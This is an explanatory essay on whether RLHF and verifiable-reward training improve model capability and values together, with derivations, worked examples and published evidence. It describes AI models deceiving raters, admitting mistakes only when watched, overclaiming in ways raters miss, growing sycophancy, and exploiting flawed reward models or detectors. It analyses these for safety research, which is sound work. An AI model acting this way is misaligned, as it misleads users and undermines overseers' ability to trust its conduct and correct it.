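# Do capability and values share one training signal? Helpfulness feedback and the effect of training on checkable tasks

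## What does it mean to say that capability and values share one training signal?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets both its skills and its conduct from training. Developers choose data and a way of scoring the model's output, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the score. Researchers disagree about whether the scoring that makes a model more skilled also makes it better behaved. If training improves skill more readily than conduct, each generation of models could be more powerful than the last without being more trustworthy.

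"Capability" here means how well a model can do a task when it tries. "Values" means the dispositions that decide what a model tries to do and what it refuses, conceals or admits. Neither word implies anything about inner experience. A model that can write a working computer virus but refuses to has the capability and, in that respect, good values. A model that agrees to write one but produces code that crashes lacks both. Much of the literature calls the values side "alignment", meaning roughly that the system tries to do what its designers intended.

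Some people expect values to lag behind capability, because feedback on capability is reliable and easy to get, while feedback on values comes from vague human judgment. Those who think the two share a training signal reply that much of capability is also learned from that vague judgment, so the two can't drift far apart.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, throughout an enormous body of writing and computer code. The loss measures the gap between its predictions and the real text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Predicting text of every kind requires grammar, facts, some reasoning, and a fair idea of how people behave and what they approve of. The pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question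 with an answer or with five more questions in the same style.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict good replies to prompts, just as they earlier trained it to predict web pages. The model learns to act as an assistant by imitating these replies, so the method requires people or other models that can already write them.

To give preference feedback, a person or another model only has to recognise which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the original model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, when people make the choices. When a model makes them, often guided by written principles, it is called AI feedback.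 A rater may prefer a response because it is more accurate, because it is clearer, or because it admits a doubt that the other one hides. In the basic method, the reward model receives only the choice, without the reason for it.

With verifiable rewards, a program judges the model's attempt at a problem by comparing its final answer with a known one or running its code against a set of tests. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate over whether skills or values generalize further beyond their training, treats formal mathematics as the cleanest case. Proof assistants such as Lean are software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so they can confirm with certainty that the proof is correct. An AI system can therefore search for proofs and learn from the ones that pass, with no human opinion involved.

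Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the working days between two dates. A program can run the function on several hundred pairs of dates with known answers and mark it in under a second. If a baker with falling sales asks whether to open a second shop, no program can mark the reply. An experienced adviser could, but another might disagree, and even the fate of the shop three years later would be weak evidence, since good advice sometimes ends badly. Open-ended tasks are those, like the baker's question, that have no automatic test of success. The review also classes moral philosophy, macroeconomics, law and running a business as open-ended.

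The line between checkable and uncheckable tasks is a little blurred. Business advice can eventually be checked, since companies that follow bad advice may go bankrupt. But reinforcement learning needs a very large number of graded answers, and a result that arrives three years later, when a bakery has failed, is not much use for training.

### Why values might lag

The best-known argument for a lag is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky observed that questions about what the world is like have something close to a single answer, and that simple training pushes a system towards it. In his phrase, reality "hits back" at a wrong belief. The belief produces a wrong prediction, which raises the loss, and gradient descent corrects whatever caused the error. Goals have no such single answer, because a system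 could hold any of an unlimited number of them and still be perfectly coherent.

Yudkowsky wrote that reality doesn't hit back against things that are "locally aligned with the loss function" over some range of test cases and misaligned over a wider range. People often shorten this to the broader claim that reality hits back at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals. A model that insults its raters will soon stop, because training penalises every insult. Yudkowsky worries about a disposition that earns full marks on the cases training covers and goes wrong on others. For example, a model might admit its mistakes whenever a rater could spot them and otherwise keep quiet. On the cases raters can judge, it behaves exactly as an honest model would, so they have no basis for scoring the two differently.

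His precedent is human evolution. It selected people strictly for reproducing their genes, yet people now fly to the Moon and use contraception. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, used the same analogy to predict that when an AI system's capabilities leap forward, its good conduct will turn out to have been shallow. The analogy is weaker evidence than its prominence suggests. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* is fairly sympathetic to the pessimists but argues that evolution is too unlike the likely training of advanced AI to support detailed lessons. Other writers dispute that humans strayed so far from what evolution selected for.

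Yudkowsky also objected to the quality of the ratings. Human raters make systematic errors, and a model that learns faithfully from their ratings learns those errors too. A model can also get a high rating by deceiving the rater, so a high rating doesn't prove good conduct. These problems are separate from the worry about local and global alignment, which is that a model's conduct in use may depart from its conduct in training, and either could arise without the other.

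Beliefs seem open to the local-and-global problem too, since a model can easily learn a false rule that fits all its training data, but skills have an outside standard that keeps correcting them after training ends, and values don't. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of models, illustrates this with an invented case. A model has learned to calculate logarithms, but it has also learned that the answer nearly always starts with a 2. Sooner or later that rule produces a wrong number, code that depends on the number fails, and a capable model looks for the fault. If training has instead taught a model to seem nice and, where it can, to make people psychologically dependent on it, nothing fails in this way. The model may notice the trait, but whether it tries to get rid of it depends on the values it already has.

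The same essay also argues that many faulty training set-ups will improve a model's capability by accident, whereas good values need carefully designed feedback. A developer who means to teach a model weather data but feeds it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake still ends up with a model that knows more than before. Even cheating a well-built checker takes skill. This is a persuasive account of why capability and values might differ, but it rests on thought experiments, and the essay offers no measurements of how often models repair a bad rule or keep a bad habit.

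In June 2022 Ramana Kumar collected the arguments for and against the idea that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that skills keep working in a wider range of new situations than good conduct does. One argument for it, a condensed version of Yudkowsky's, is that the world corrects beliefs and predictions more reliably than any training process corrects motives, so training affects capability more strongly and strong general capability develops first. Another is that data about the world is cheaper and more abundant than data about what people prefer.

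The shared-signal reply responds to Kumar's version. That version is also easier to test than claims about unlimited possible goals, because researchers can look at what feedback a model received for its skills, what feedback it received for its conduct, and how good each was.

### Preference data hits back too

The reply in the same collection was that developers also build loss functions from preference data, and these penalise a model for behaving badly just as an ordinary loss function penalises it for predicting badly. The pressures towards good behaviour and accurate prediction therefore look symmetrical. Developers also work hard on datasets that describe safe behaviour, and better models could help improve them.

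The first objection to this reply in the discussion that followed was that training penalizes a model for a high loss, not for being misaligned, and the loss function doesn't capture what people want. If deceiving the raters improves the ratings, training favours deceit. Making the pressure from preference data as strong as the pressure from reality would then only make training produce deceit more efficiently.

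Another participant rejected the terms of the objection, arguing that a reward strengthens some habits and weakens others rather than describing a goal for the model to adopt. A model that is penalised every time someone catches it lying may become honest, or it may learn some stranger rule that gives the same results. A score that would be a hopeless definition of good conduct could therefore still produce good conduct, depending on which habits it strengthens. That seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the dispute one for experiments to settle. A third participant, however, observed that almost any feedback on a reasonably difficult task, even bad feedback, selects for capability, which is a problem for anyone who thinks training affects capability and values symmetrically.

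In the reply in Kumar's collection, reality shapes capability and preferences shape values. On the shared-signal reply, preferences shape both when a model learns to write a persuasive essay, advise the baker or draft a research plan, because the feedback comes from a rater. The rater's choice rewards both better argument and candour, and the model learns both from a single score. If models learn open-ended work this way, then feedback on skill is as vague as feedback on values for a large part of what people use models for.

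A different optimistic argument, which *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* credits to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, often appears alongside this one. They argue that alignment generalises further than capability, because knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to bring it about. The review's author, for instance, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. A model that has absorbed such preferences could apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do. This argument concerns how far values reach once a model has them, and it doesn't depend on skill and values having a common source. The review responds that much depends on whether the motive is robust enough to survive when an AI system keeps discovering new options and new ways of thinking without a human in the loop.

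### The claim that safety and capability work belong together

OpenAI has made a related claim about research. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, because the two are "correlated in many ways", and reported that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. That is possible only if safety can progress faster than capability, so OpenAI was claiming only that the two are correlated. In 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* takes a similar position, holding that sufficient progress on alignment will require AI systems that iterate alongside the company's researchers.

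These are statements about how laboratories should organise their work, and they could be true or false whether or not capability and values share a training signal. Even if the signals were entirely separate, the statements could be true because, for instance, safety researchers need a strong model to study.

Treating capability and values as one thing is appealing partly because of loose definitions. In *Alignment and capabilities*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the questioner points out that programmers want a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and more in line with their intentions. If "aligned" means "does what the user wants", then almost any improvement in skill is by definition an improvement in alignment, and the two can't be separated. The exchange also contains better evidence. Debate, a safety technique that OpenAI researchers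 proposed in 2018, also improved accuracy at classifying images, and the questioner's loose impression was that RLHF, which began as an alignment method, had brought large gains in capability.

The respondent in that exchange replied that alignment work may well make a system more useful, but that advances in capability mostly don't improve alignment. Faster chips, better optimisation algorithms and the transformer (the network design used in modern language models) were cited as advances that made AI more capable without changing what it tries to do. The respondent's human example was the high-functioning sociopath, who can plan, persuade and invent but lacks what inclines other people to compassion. The questioner was not fully convinced, and noted that GPT-4 gave users answers closer to what they wanted than GPT-3 did, mostly because of more computing power. If "values" means only what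 a model tries to do, that example shows only that GPT-4 was better at the job.

There is also a less charitable reading of the companies' position. *What just happened?*, a critical history, argues that the concept of "alignment research" was twisted towards boosting capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. A company that sells capability has an obvious reason to like the idea that capability and safety are inseparable. This motive is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

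### Three premises and two readings

The shared-signal reply has three parts, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

1. Models learn much of their capability on open-ended tasks from preference feedback.
2. The same feedback shapes their values.
3. Therefore capability and values cannot diverge much.

The first premise concerns where skill comes from. The main alternative explanation is pretraining, since preference feedback might mostly bring out abilities that the model already had. The second premise is that the feedback shapes values, though not necessarily for the better, because raters who reward flattery, for example, also shape values.

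The third has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that, in ordinary practice, training that makes a model better at its work usually makes it behave better too. The strong reading is that no training developers could realistically carry out would greatly raise capability while leaving values unchanged or making them worse.

People who defend the reply tend to cite evidence for the weak reading, but only the strong reading would justify their reassurance. A model might gain a lot of skill and a little honesty with each round of training. The two would be strongly correlated, yet values would fall further behind capability, as the pessimists predicted. The strong reading would rule out a serious lag, but a single clear case of capability and values separating is enough to refute it.

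A similar mistake occurs with the "alignment tax", the capability a model loses through training for good conduct. Sometimes the tax is negative, meaning that the training makes the model more capable. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that alignment work could, on average, make a system more useful even if a friendly transformative AI remained harder to build than one that might be friendly or dangerous. The commenter thought it much too hasty to be optimistic based on the negative tax alone.

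The strong reading doesn't follow from the first two premises, even if both are fully accepted. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on how data shapes what networks learn, argues that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. Suppose two models learned everything from one reward model and reached the same score, but one routinely admits its mistakes and the other admits them only when a rater might notice. They had the same signal and may write equally good essays, but they have different values. For the conclusion to hold, something else has to steer training towards the first model, and the reply as it stands doesn't identify it. Perhaps it is the human writing in pretraining, or the fact that a plain habit is easier to learn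 than a conditional one.

The more recent challenge is to the first premise. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has become central to how developers train their strongest models, the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. A test suite doesn't check whether the model was candid with its user. To the extent that capability now comes from such checks, its training signal is separate from preference feedback. This restores the easily obtained, reliable feedback on skill that the original argument relied on and the shared-signal reply had tried to rule out. The Goodfire essay predicts that the difficulty will grow as more of training consists of long reinforcement learning tasks, which leave plenty of room for unexpected behaviour.

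How much this weakens the argument depends on whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones, because the first premise is about open-ended work. When OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was still new, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reported that such models had improved on new problems in science and mathematics, and mentioned a rumour that they had become slightly worse at poetry. If skill stays that close to the training tasks, models still learn to advise the baker from raters. If it spreads, a model could become a much better adviser without any rater having judged its advice.

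## How can one preference score train both skill and conduct?

Preference training combines everything a rater thinks about an answer into one number, the reward model's score. The mathematics of how raters' choices become scores, and how those scores change the model, gives an exact condition for skill and conduct to improve together.

### From choices to a score

Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her lease lets her move out early. A rater reads two answers and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the choice between answers a and b depends only on the difference between their scores:

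P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and each point of lead multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e. An answer therefore wins about 73% of comparisons when it leads by one point, 88% when it leads by two and 95% when it leads by three.

Developers know the choices and train the reward model so that, under the formula, its scores make those choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions.

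Putting all answers on a single scale is a substantial assumption. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the formula requires a to beat c 88% of the time. But real raters may judge one pair on accuracy and the next on tone, and then no set of scores fits their choices exactly.

### What training does with the score

Take one prompt, and let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y. Let π(y) be the probability after training. If training maximised the average score and nothing else, the model would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer, including when that answer owed its score to a mistake in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which studies the limits of this penalty, it can prevent unstable behaviour and overfitting to the reward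 model. Training then tries to maximise

(average score under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model favours answers it used to give rarely. The weight β sets how much this divergence counts against the score, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

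This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Differentiating with respect to each π(y), with the probabilities required to add up to one, gives

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + constant = 0

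Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Physicists have long known the result as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

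When β is 1, the solution multiplies the model's old odds of giving *a* rather than *b* by the rater's odds of preferring *a* to *b*. If the model used to give the two answers equally often and raters prefer *a* by three to one, the model will now give *a* three times as often as *b*.

Real training only approximates this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the algorithms in use optimise substitutes for the stated objective, and that the same objective describes training on verifiable rewards, with a different source for r. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. The formula can therefore show which way the score shifts the model's answers to the training prompts, but not how the model will answer other prompts.

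### The covariance rule

Let v(y) be any trait of an answer, for instance 1 if the answer is candid and 0 if it isn't. The average of v is then the share of candid answers. To see how that share moves as developers push harder on the score, write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means more pressure. From the solution above,

E[v] = Σ π_ref(y) · v(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(λr(y))

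Differentiate this with respect to λ. In the numerator, each exponential brings down a factor of r(y), which produces the average of v times r. The change in Z subtracts the average of v times the average of r. The result is

dE[v]/dλ = E[v·r] − E[v]·E[r] = Cov(v, r)

This is the covariance of the trait and the score over the answers the model gives at that level of pressure. It is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to score above average, and negative if they tend to score below. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that covers the whole change from the starting model, and use it to explain why preference training can make models tell users what they want to hear. (They write β for what is 1/β here.)

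The rule applies in the same way to skills and values. Correctness rises if correct answers score better, and the same is true of candour. A shared score improves both only if each has a positive covariance with it.

For a yes-or-no trait the covariance splits into two factors. If a share p of the answers has the trait, then

Cov(v, r) = p(1 − p) × (mean score with the trait − mean score without it)

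The gap in scores comes from the raters, while the factor p(1 − p) comes from the model and is largest when the model is evenly split. If the model overclaims in only 1% of its answers, the factor is about 25 times smaller than if it overclaims in half of them, so even raters who prefer overclaiming will have little effect at first. Shapira and colleagues note that a biased score has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes.

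### Two raters and four answers

An answer to the tenant's question can be correct or wrong about the lease, and it can be candid about how sure the model is or overclaim by stating a guess as a certainty. Suppose the starting model gives these four kinds of answer equally often and β is 1. A careful rater knows the law and notices overclaiming, while a dazzled rater knows the law fairly well but is impressed by confidence.

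| Answer | Share before training | Careful rater's score | Share after training | Dazzled rater's score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, candid | 25% | 3 | 56.0% | 2 | 20.6% |
| Correct, overclaiming | 25% | 2 | 20.6% | 3 | 56.0% |
| Wrong, candid | 25% | 2 | 20.6% | 0 | 2.8% |
| Wrong, overclaiming | 25% | 0 | 2.8% | 2 | 20.6% |

The careful rater's column comes from replacing the scores with exp(3), exp(2), exp(2) and exp(0), which are 20.1, 7.4, 7.4 and 1. These add up to 35.9, and each answer's share is its number divided by that total. The shares of correct answers and of candid answers both rise from 50% to about 77%. With the dazzled rater, the share of correct answers again reaches 77%, but the share of candid answers falls to 23%.

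The sign of a trait's covariance with the rater's score predicts whether training raises or lowers that trait. Before training, correctness has a covariance of 0.375 with either rater's score, while candour has a covariance of 0.375 with the careful rater's score and −0.375 with the dazzled rater's. More pressure widens the difference in candour between the two raters. If β drops to one half, correctness reaches 89% with either rater, while candour reaches 89% with the careful rater and drops to 11% with the dazzled one.

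A developer who saw only the correctness figures couldn't tell which rater had supplied the preference scores. In both cases a single score shaped skill and conduct, as in the shared-signal reply, but with the dazzled rater the two moved in opposite directions. The reply's first two premises are true in this example, and the third is false.

Conduct can improve even when raters ignore it. Suppose a rater gives one point for a correct answer and ignores candour, and the starting model tends to be candid when it is right and to overclaim when it is wrong. Of its answers, 40% are correct and candid, 10% are correct and overclaiming, 10% are wrong and candid, and 40% are wrong and overclaiming. Training at β = 1 raises correctness from 50% to 73%. It also raises candour from 50% to 64%, because the starting model's candid answers were more often correct. If that pattern were reversed, candour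 would fall to 36%. A link between skill and conduct can therefore come from the starting model rather than the raters, which also matters for automatic checks that measure only correctness.

### When the rater misses some of the bad conduct

The careful rater notices every overclaim, which is hard to do. Suppose instead that half of the model's overclaims are easy to spot and half aren't. Candid answers make up 50% of answers and score 2. Obvious overclaims make up 25% and score 0. Subtle overclaims make up the other 25% and score 3, because the rater mistakes them for well-founded confidence.

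Overclaiming answers average 1.5 points and candid ones 2, so the covariance at the start favours candour. Light pressure (β = 4) does raise the share of candid answers slightly, to 51%, but stronger pressure lowers it to 41% at β = 1 and 21% at β = 1/2. At β = 1, obvious overclaims have fallen from 25% to 3% of answers, so the problem looks nearly solved to the rater, but overclaims the rater misses have risen to 56% of answers.

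Shapira and colleagues describe a general effect of strong optimisation. It gives more and more weight to the highest scores, so a few bad answers with very high scores can outweigh a good average and reverse the direction of training. A pilot run with light optimisation could therefore look reassuring but be a poor guide to the full run.

The penalty for leaving the starting model limits this drift, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that it fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few errors are enormous. If some rare, useless answer has an extremely high score, a model can raise its average score a great deal by giving that answer slightly more often, which barely increases its divergence from the starting model.

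### Which rater is realistic?

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, never expected raters to catch everything. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that one reason simple versions of RLHF may fail is that an action's consequences are hard to evaluate. RLHF produces models that don't do things that look bad, he writes, but some bad things look fine. For the same reason, he does not automatically associate progress on RLHF with progress on alignment.

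*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more reassuring about the models of its time. It argues that people could still understand what those models were doing by reviewing it directly, though they sometimes needed another model's help with long transcripts. This means raters could judge answers carefully, but not that all of them would. A lawyer with an afternoon to spare could find the weak spots in the tenant's answer, but someone comparing dozens of answers an hour might well miss them.

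Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts that each contained a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the models on average scored agreement above correction. The researchers then checked whether the direction of this gap predicted the effect of selection, by drawing several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where the gap favoured it and less common on the others. This result supports the rule, although the procedure is simpler than full reinforcement learning. It also means that the same reward model can score answers as the careful rater would on some prompts and as the dazzled rater would on others.

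Developers can also correct a score if they can detect the bad trait. Shapira and colleagues work out that the smallest change that stops training from increasing the trait is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every answer that shows it. For the dazzled rater, subtracting about 1.19 points from each overclaiming answer returns candour to 50% and raises correctness to 81%, slightly higher than without the correction. The link between skill and conduct therefore depends on choices developers make. The correction needs a reliable detector of overclaiming, and the researchers warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

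### Does nearly any feedback favour skill?

In the example, both raters improved correctness but only one improved candour. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this is normal. In the discussion of Kumar's list, he remarked that almost any feedback on a reasonably difficult task selects for capability. Reasoning, planning and understanding the situation help a model score well under nearly any scheme. In terms of the rule, the covariance between skill and score is almost always positive, while the covariance between candour and score depends on the rater.

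If this is right, one signal could reliably improve capability while having inconsistent effects on values. But the example partly assumed this result, because both raters could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Suppose instead that a rater knows no law and gives 3 points to any confident answer, 1 to a candid correct answer and 0 to a candid wrong one. Suppose also that the starting model's wrong answers tend to be confident, in the same 40/10/10/40 proportions as before. At β = 1, correctness falls from 50% to 28% and candour falls to 11%, so bad feedback can worsen both at once.

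Wentworth could fairly reply that this model hasn't lost any capability, since it may know as much about leases as it did before. Training has changed the kind of answer it gives and has probably made it better at impressing people who know no law, which is also a skill. I think this reply saves his claim but weakens it, because feedback on open-ended work selects for whatever earns the rating. If raters can't judge advice about leases, training may produce a model that is very good at pleasing them but no better at advising tenants.

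Not all flawed labels favour skill over values. The Goodfire essay emphasises that general ability lowers the loss even when the training data contain mistakes, but random mistakes are fairly harmless to values too. Suppose the careful rater stops paying attention and tosses a coin on half of all pairs. A win rate of 73% falls to 62%, and a gap of one point shrinks to just under half a point. Training pushes less hard towards correctness and candour, but both still rise. The asymmetry between skill and values has to come from systematic errors, such as a steady preference for agreeable answers over sincere ones. More examples don't correct these errors, because every batch contains them.

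Another argument in that essay applies even if raters are careful. A model with something like human empathy might spend part of its time on a maths problem wondering whether solving endless maths problems is worthwhile. A model with a stranger but more single-minded objective would score slightly better, so training would favour it. More generally, the essay predicts that a truly well-meaning model would sometimes disagree with its graders and lose points for it.

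The effect of a slight scoring disadvantage depends on how hard training pushes. Suppose the empathetic and the single-minded disposition start out equally common, and the empathetic one scores 0.03 points lower. At β = 1, the empathetic disposition still accounts for 49% of the answers, but at β = 0.01 it accounts for only about 5%. So the claim that better-scoring objectives will outcompete good ones holds if training pushes hard enough and long enough, but is close to false if it pushes gently. The essay doesn't estimate how large these disadvantages are, and they can't be calculated from the formula. The argument should worry people most when reinforcement learning runs are long and the penalty is weak.

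### Reward and what a model comes to want

In that discussion, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, held that rewards strengthen habits without giving the model a goal to pursue, so penalties for lying might teach honesty or some stranger rule. He therefore thinks alignment researchers should ask which rewards reliably develop the right kind of thinking, and that it is a mistake to search for a score that would be safe to maximise.

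The covariance rule is compatible with this, because it predicts which answers become common but not the thinking behind them. The trained model in the careful rater's column might have learned to be candid or to predict what this rater notices, and either habit would produce the same 77%. Turner's point means we can't assume that a flawed score will produce a model intent on exploiting the flaw. But it gives no reason to expect candor over predicting the rater, and when the score rewards overclaiming, as the dazzled rater's does, training strengthens some habit of overclaiming.

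Wentworth answered that he had a different feedback signal in mind: the developers' own impression of the result. Developers choose a reward, train a model, look at the result and adjust the reward, so their impression finally decides what gets built. People often can't tell that something went wrong, even afterwards. A team using the dazzled rater would see rising correctness and satisfied ratings, and would have no obvious reason to change anything. After the two talked in person, Turner agreed that developers can't solve alignment by treating the model as a black box and tweaking the process until the model seems well behaved, at least without substantial theory to interpret what they see. He still didn't see why anyone should expect human approval to fail horribly as a reward.

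Christiano's essay suggests a way to test part of this disagreement. Developers can train a model with a weak overseer on tasks where a stronger overseer can validate the outputs. For example, a law student could rate the model's answers about leases during training, and an experienced housing lawyer could audit them afterwards. If the lawyer finds that candour fell while the student's ratings rose, the covariance had the wrong sign. This works only while a stronger overseer exists, so it can't show what happens with models whose work nobody can judge.

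*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* describes a thought experiment that supports Turner on one point and Wentworth on another. An imaginary designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them a reward system that includes pain, hunger and a taste for sugar, and then doesn't intervene. People don't simply pursue reward. Most don't want to take cocaine, although it would strongly stimulate their reward system. Yet as technology has advanced, human culture has drifted towards things that satisfy these drives more directly, such as ice cream, video games and social media. Ev would be surprised by the result even though she designed every drive herself. This is still an analogy, but learning within a human life is closer to training a model than natural selection is, and it shows that a learner can forgo reward and still end up far from what its designer intended.

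### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues for the opposite asymmetry, starting from how reward models are built. A reward model is often a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a large language model. If such a small addition can score answers well, the large model must already contain most of what is needed to judge them. Language models also seem to judge whether situations are ethical about as well as people do, which Millidge expects because people constantly write about their values.

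His other reasons are more general. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. He argues that most human problems come from people not knowing what they want or being unable to achieve it, and that few come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. A system that is unsure whether something is good can also assume it is bad and lose little, but it has no equally simple option when it is unsure how to act.

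The strongest evidence comes from reward models, but most of it concerns the ability to judge answers, which is itself a capability. A model that can tell a candid answer from an overclaiming one can use that ability to be candid or to overclaim only where raters won't notice. A small network could learn an easily impressed rater's preferences just as readily as a careful rater's, so the ease of reward modelling is little evidence of whether the preferences are good.

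Millidge's argument supports the shared-signal reply better if it is about the reward model. Suppose developers start with good judgments and the reward model applies them correctly to new tasks, including tasks on which the model being trained is still weak. Then candour would still covary positively with the score as capability grows, and skill and conduct could keep improving together. Millidge acknowledges that a reward model may have adversarial modes, bad answers that it scores highly, and that a model much more powerful than the reward model could find them if it optimises directly against the score without a penalty. He writes that this gap in power is typical of current systems. He also says that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in a model that acts partly from learned habit and partly from planning.

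## How much of a model's capability comes from preference feedback?

The first premise of the shared-signal reply is that models learn much of their capability on open-ended tasks from preference feedback. Whether that is true depends on what counts as capability. A pretrained model already has much latent skill, knowledge and ability that may appear only after careful prompting or many attempts. Preference feedback could add readiness, the habit of using that latent skill whenever someone asks. Or it could add new skill, the ability to do things the pretrained model could not do with any prompt or any reasonable number of attempts.

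Suppose the tenant asks a model that has only been pretrained about her lease, and it continues with three more questions about leases. It may answer correctly if she first shows it a few questions about other leases, each with a good answer. In that case, the model already had the skill but didn't readily use it when she asked directly. If it misreads her lease whatever the prompt, it still needs to learn the skill.

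Researchers can roughly separate readiness from new skill by letting a model try each problem many times. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes such a test on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code raised a small model's average score on a single attempt from 55.0% to 67.6%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved 27 of the 30 at least once both before and after this training. The training had made it more dependable on problems it could already sometimes solve. When the model learned from a stronger one instead, it solved 28. The researchers take this as a sign of wider ability, though the difference is only one problem. Both kinds of training differ from preference feedback, but comparing single attempts with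 the best of many also helps in interpreting the evidence about preferences.

### What the early comparisons measured

The best-known evidence that preference feedback makes models more capable comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from OpenAI's GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning and ranked outputs for RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned one 85% of the time.

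Much of that gap was a difference in readiness. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a "few-shot" prompt, which contains some examples of the task done well, the tuned model's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the tuned model's lead shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.9, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap without any training. This estimate is rough because the win rates have margins of error of three or four percentage points.

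Imitation accounts for some of the rest. The fairest test of the preference stage compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the contractors' written answers but not on their rankings. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time, a lead of about one point. So preference feedback added something they valued beyond what the model had learned from good examples.

However, preference training lowered scores on several standard tests, which covered answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. They worried that it would give people a reason to use less aligned models that did better on these tasks.

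In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found almost the opposite in their larger models. They collected preferences from crowdworkers who talked with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Some crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could train against it. The researchers then averaged the models' scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models scored much lower after the feedback training than before it. The two largest scored higher when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

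OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on some individual exams changed more, with GRE quantitative rising from 57.5% to 67.5% and SAT math falling from 91.4% to 86.2%. Some of this is probably noise, since ten points on a forty-question exam is only four answers. The report concludes that the training did not substantially change what the base model could do.

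### Why they seem to disagree

The three studies gave very different weight to readiness. InstructGPT's raters read whole replies to requests, so an untuned model that went off topic lost even if it could have answered correctly. A multiple-choice exam requires much less readiness, because the model only has to pick one of the options given. The GPT-4 report acknowledges that a comparison on written answers would be harder to interpret, because its method of collecting them probably favours a model that follows instructions.

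Bai and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they gave the same models the same tests with and without examples in the prompt. In the large models, preference training helped only when the prompt had no examples. Like the examples, the training seems to have made clear what kind of answer the test required. If it had added much new skill in these subjects, some of the gain should have remained when the prompt contained examples.

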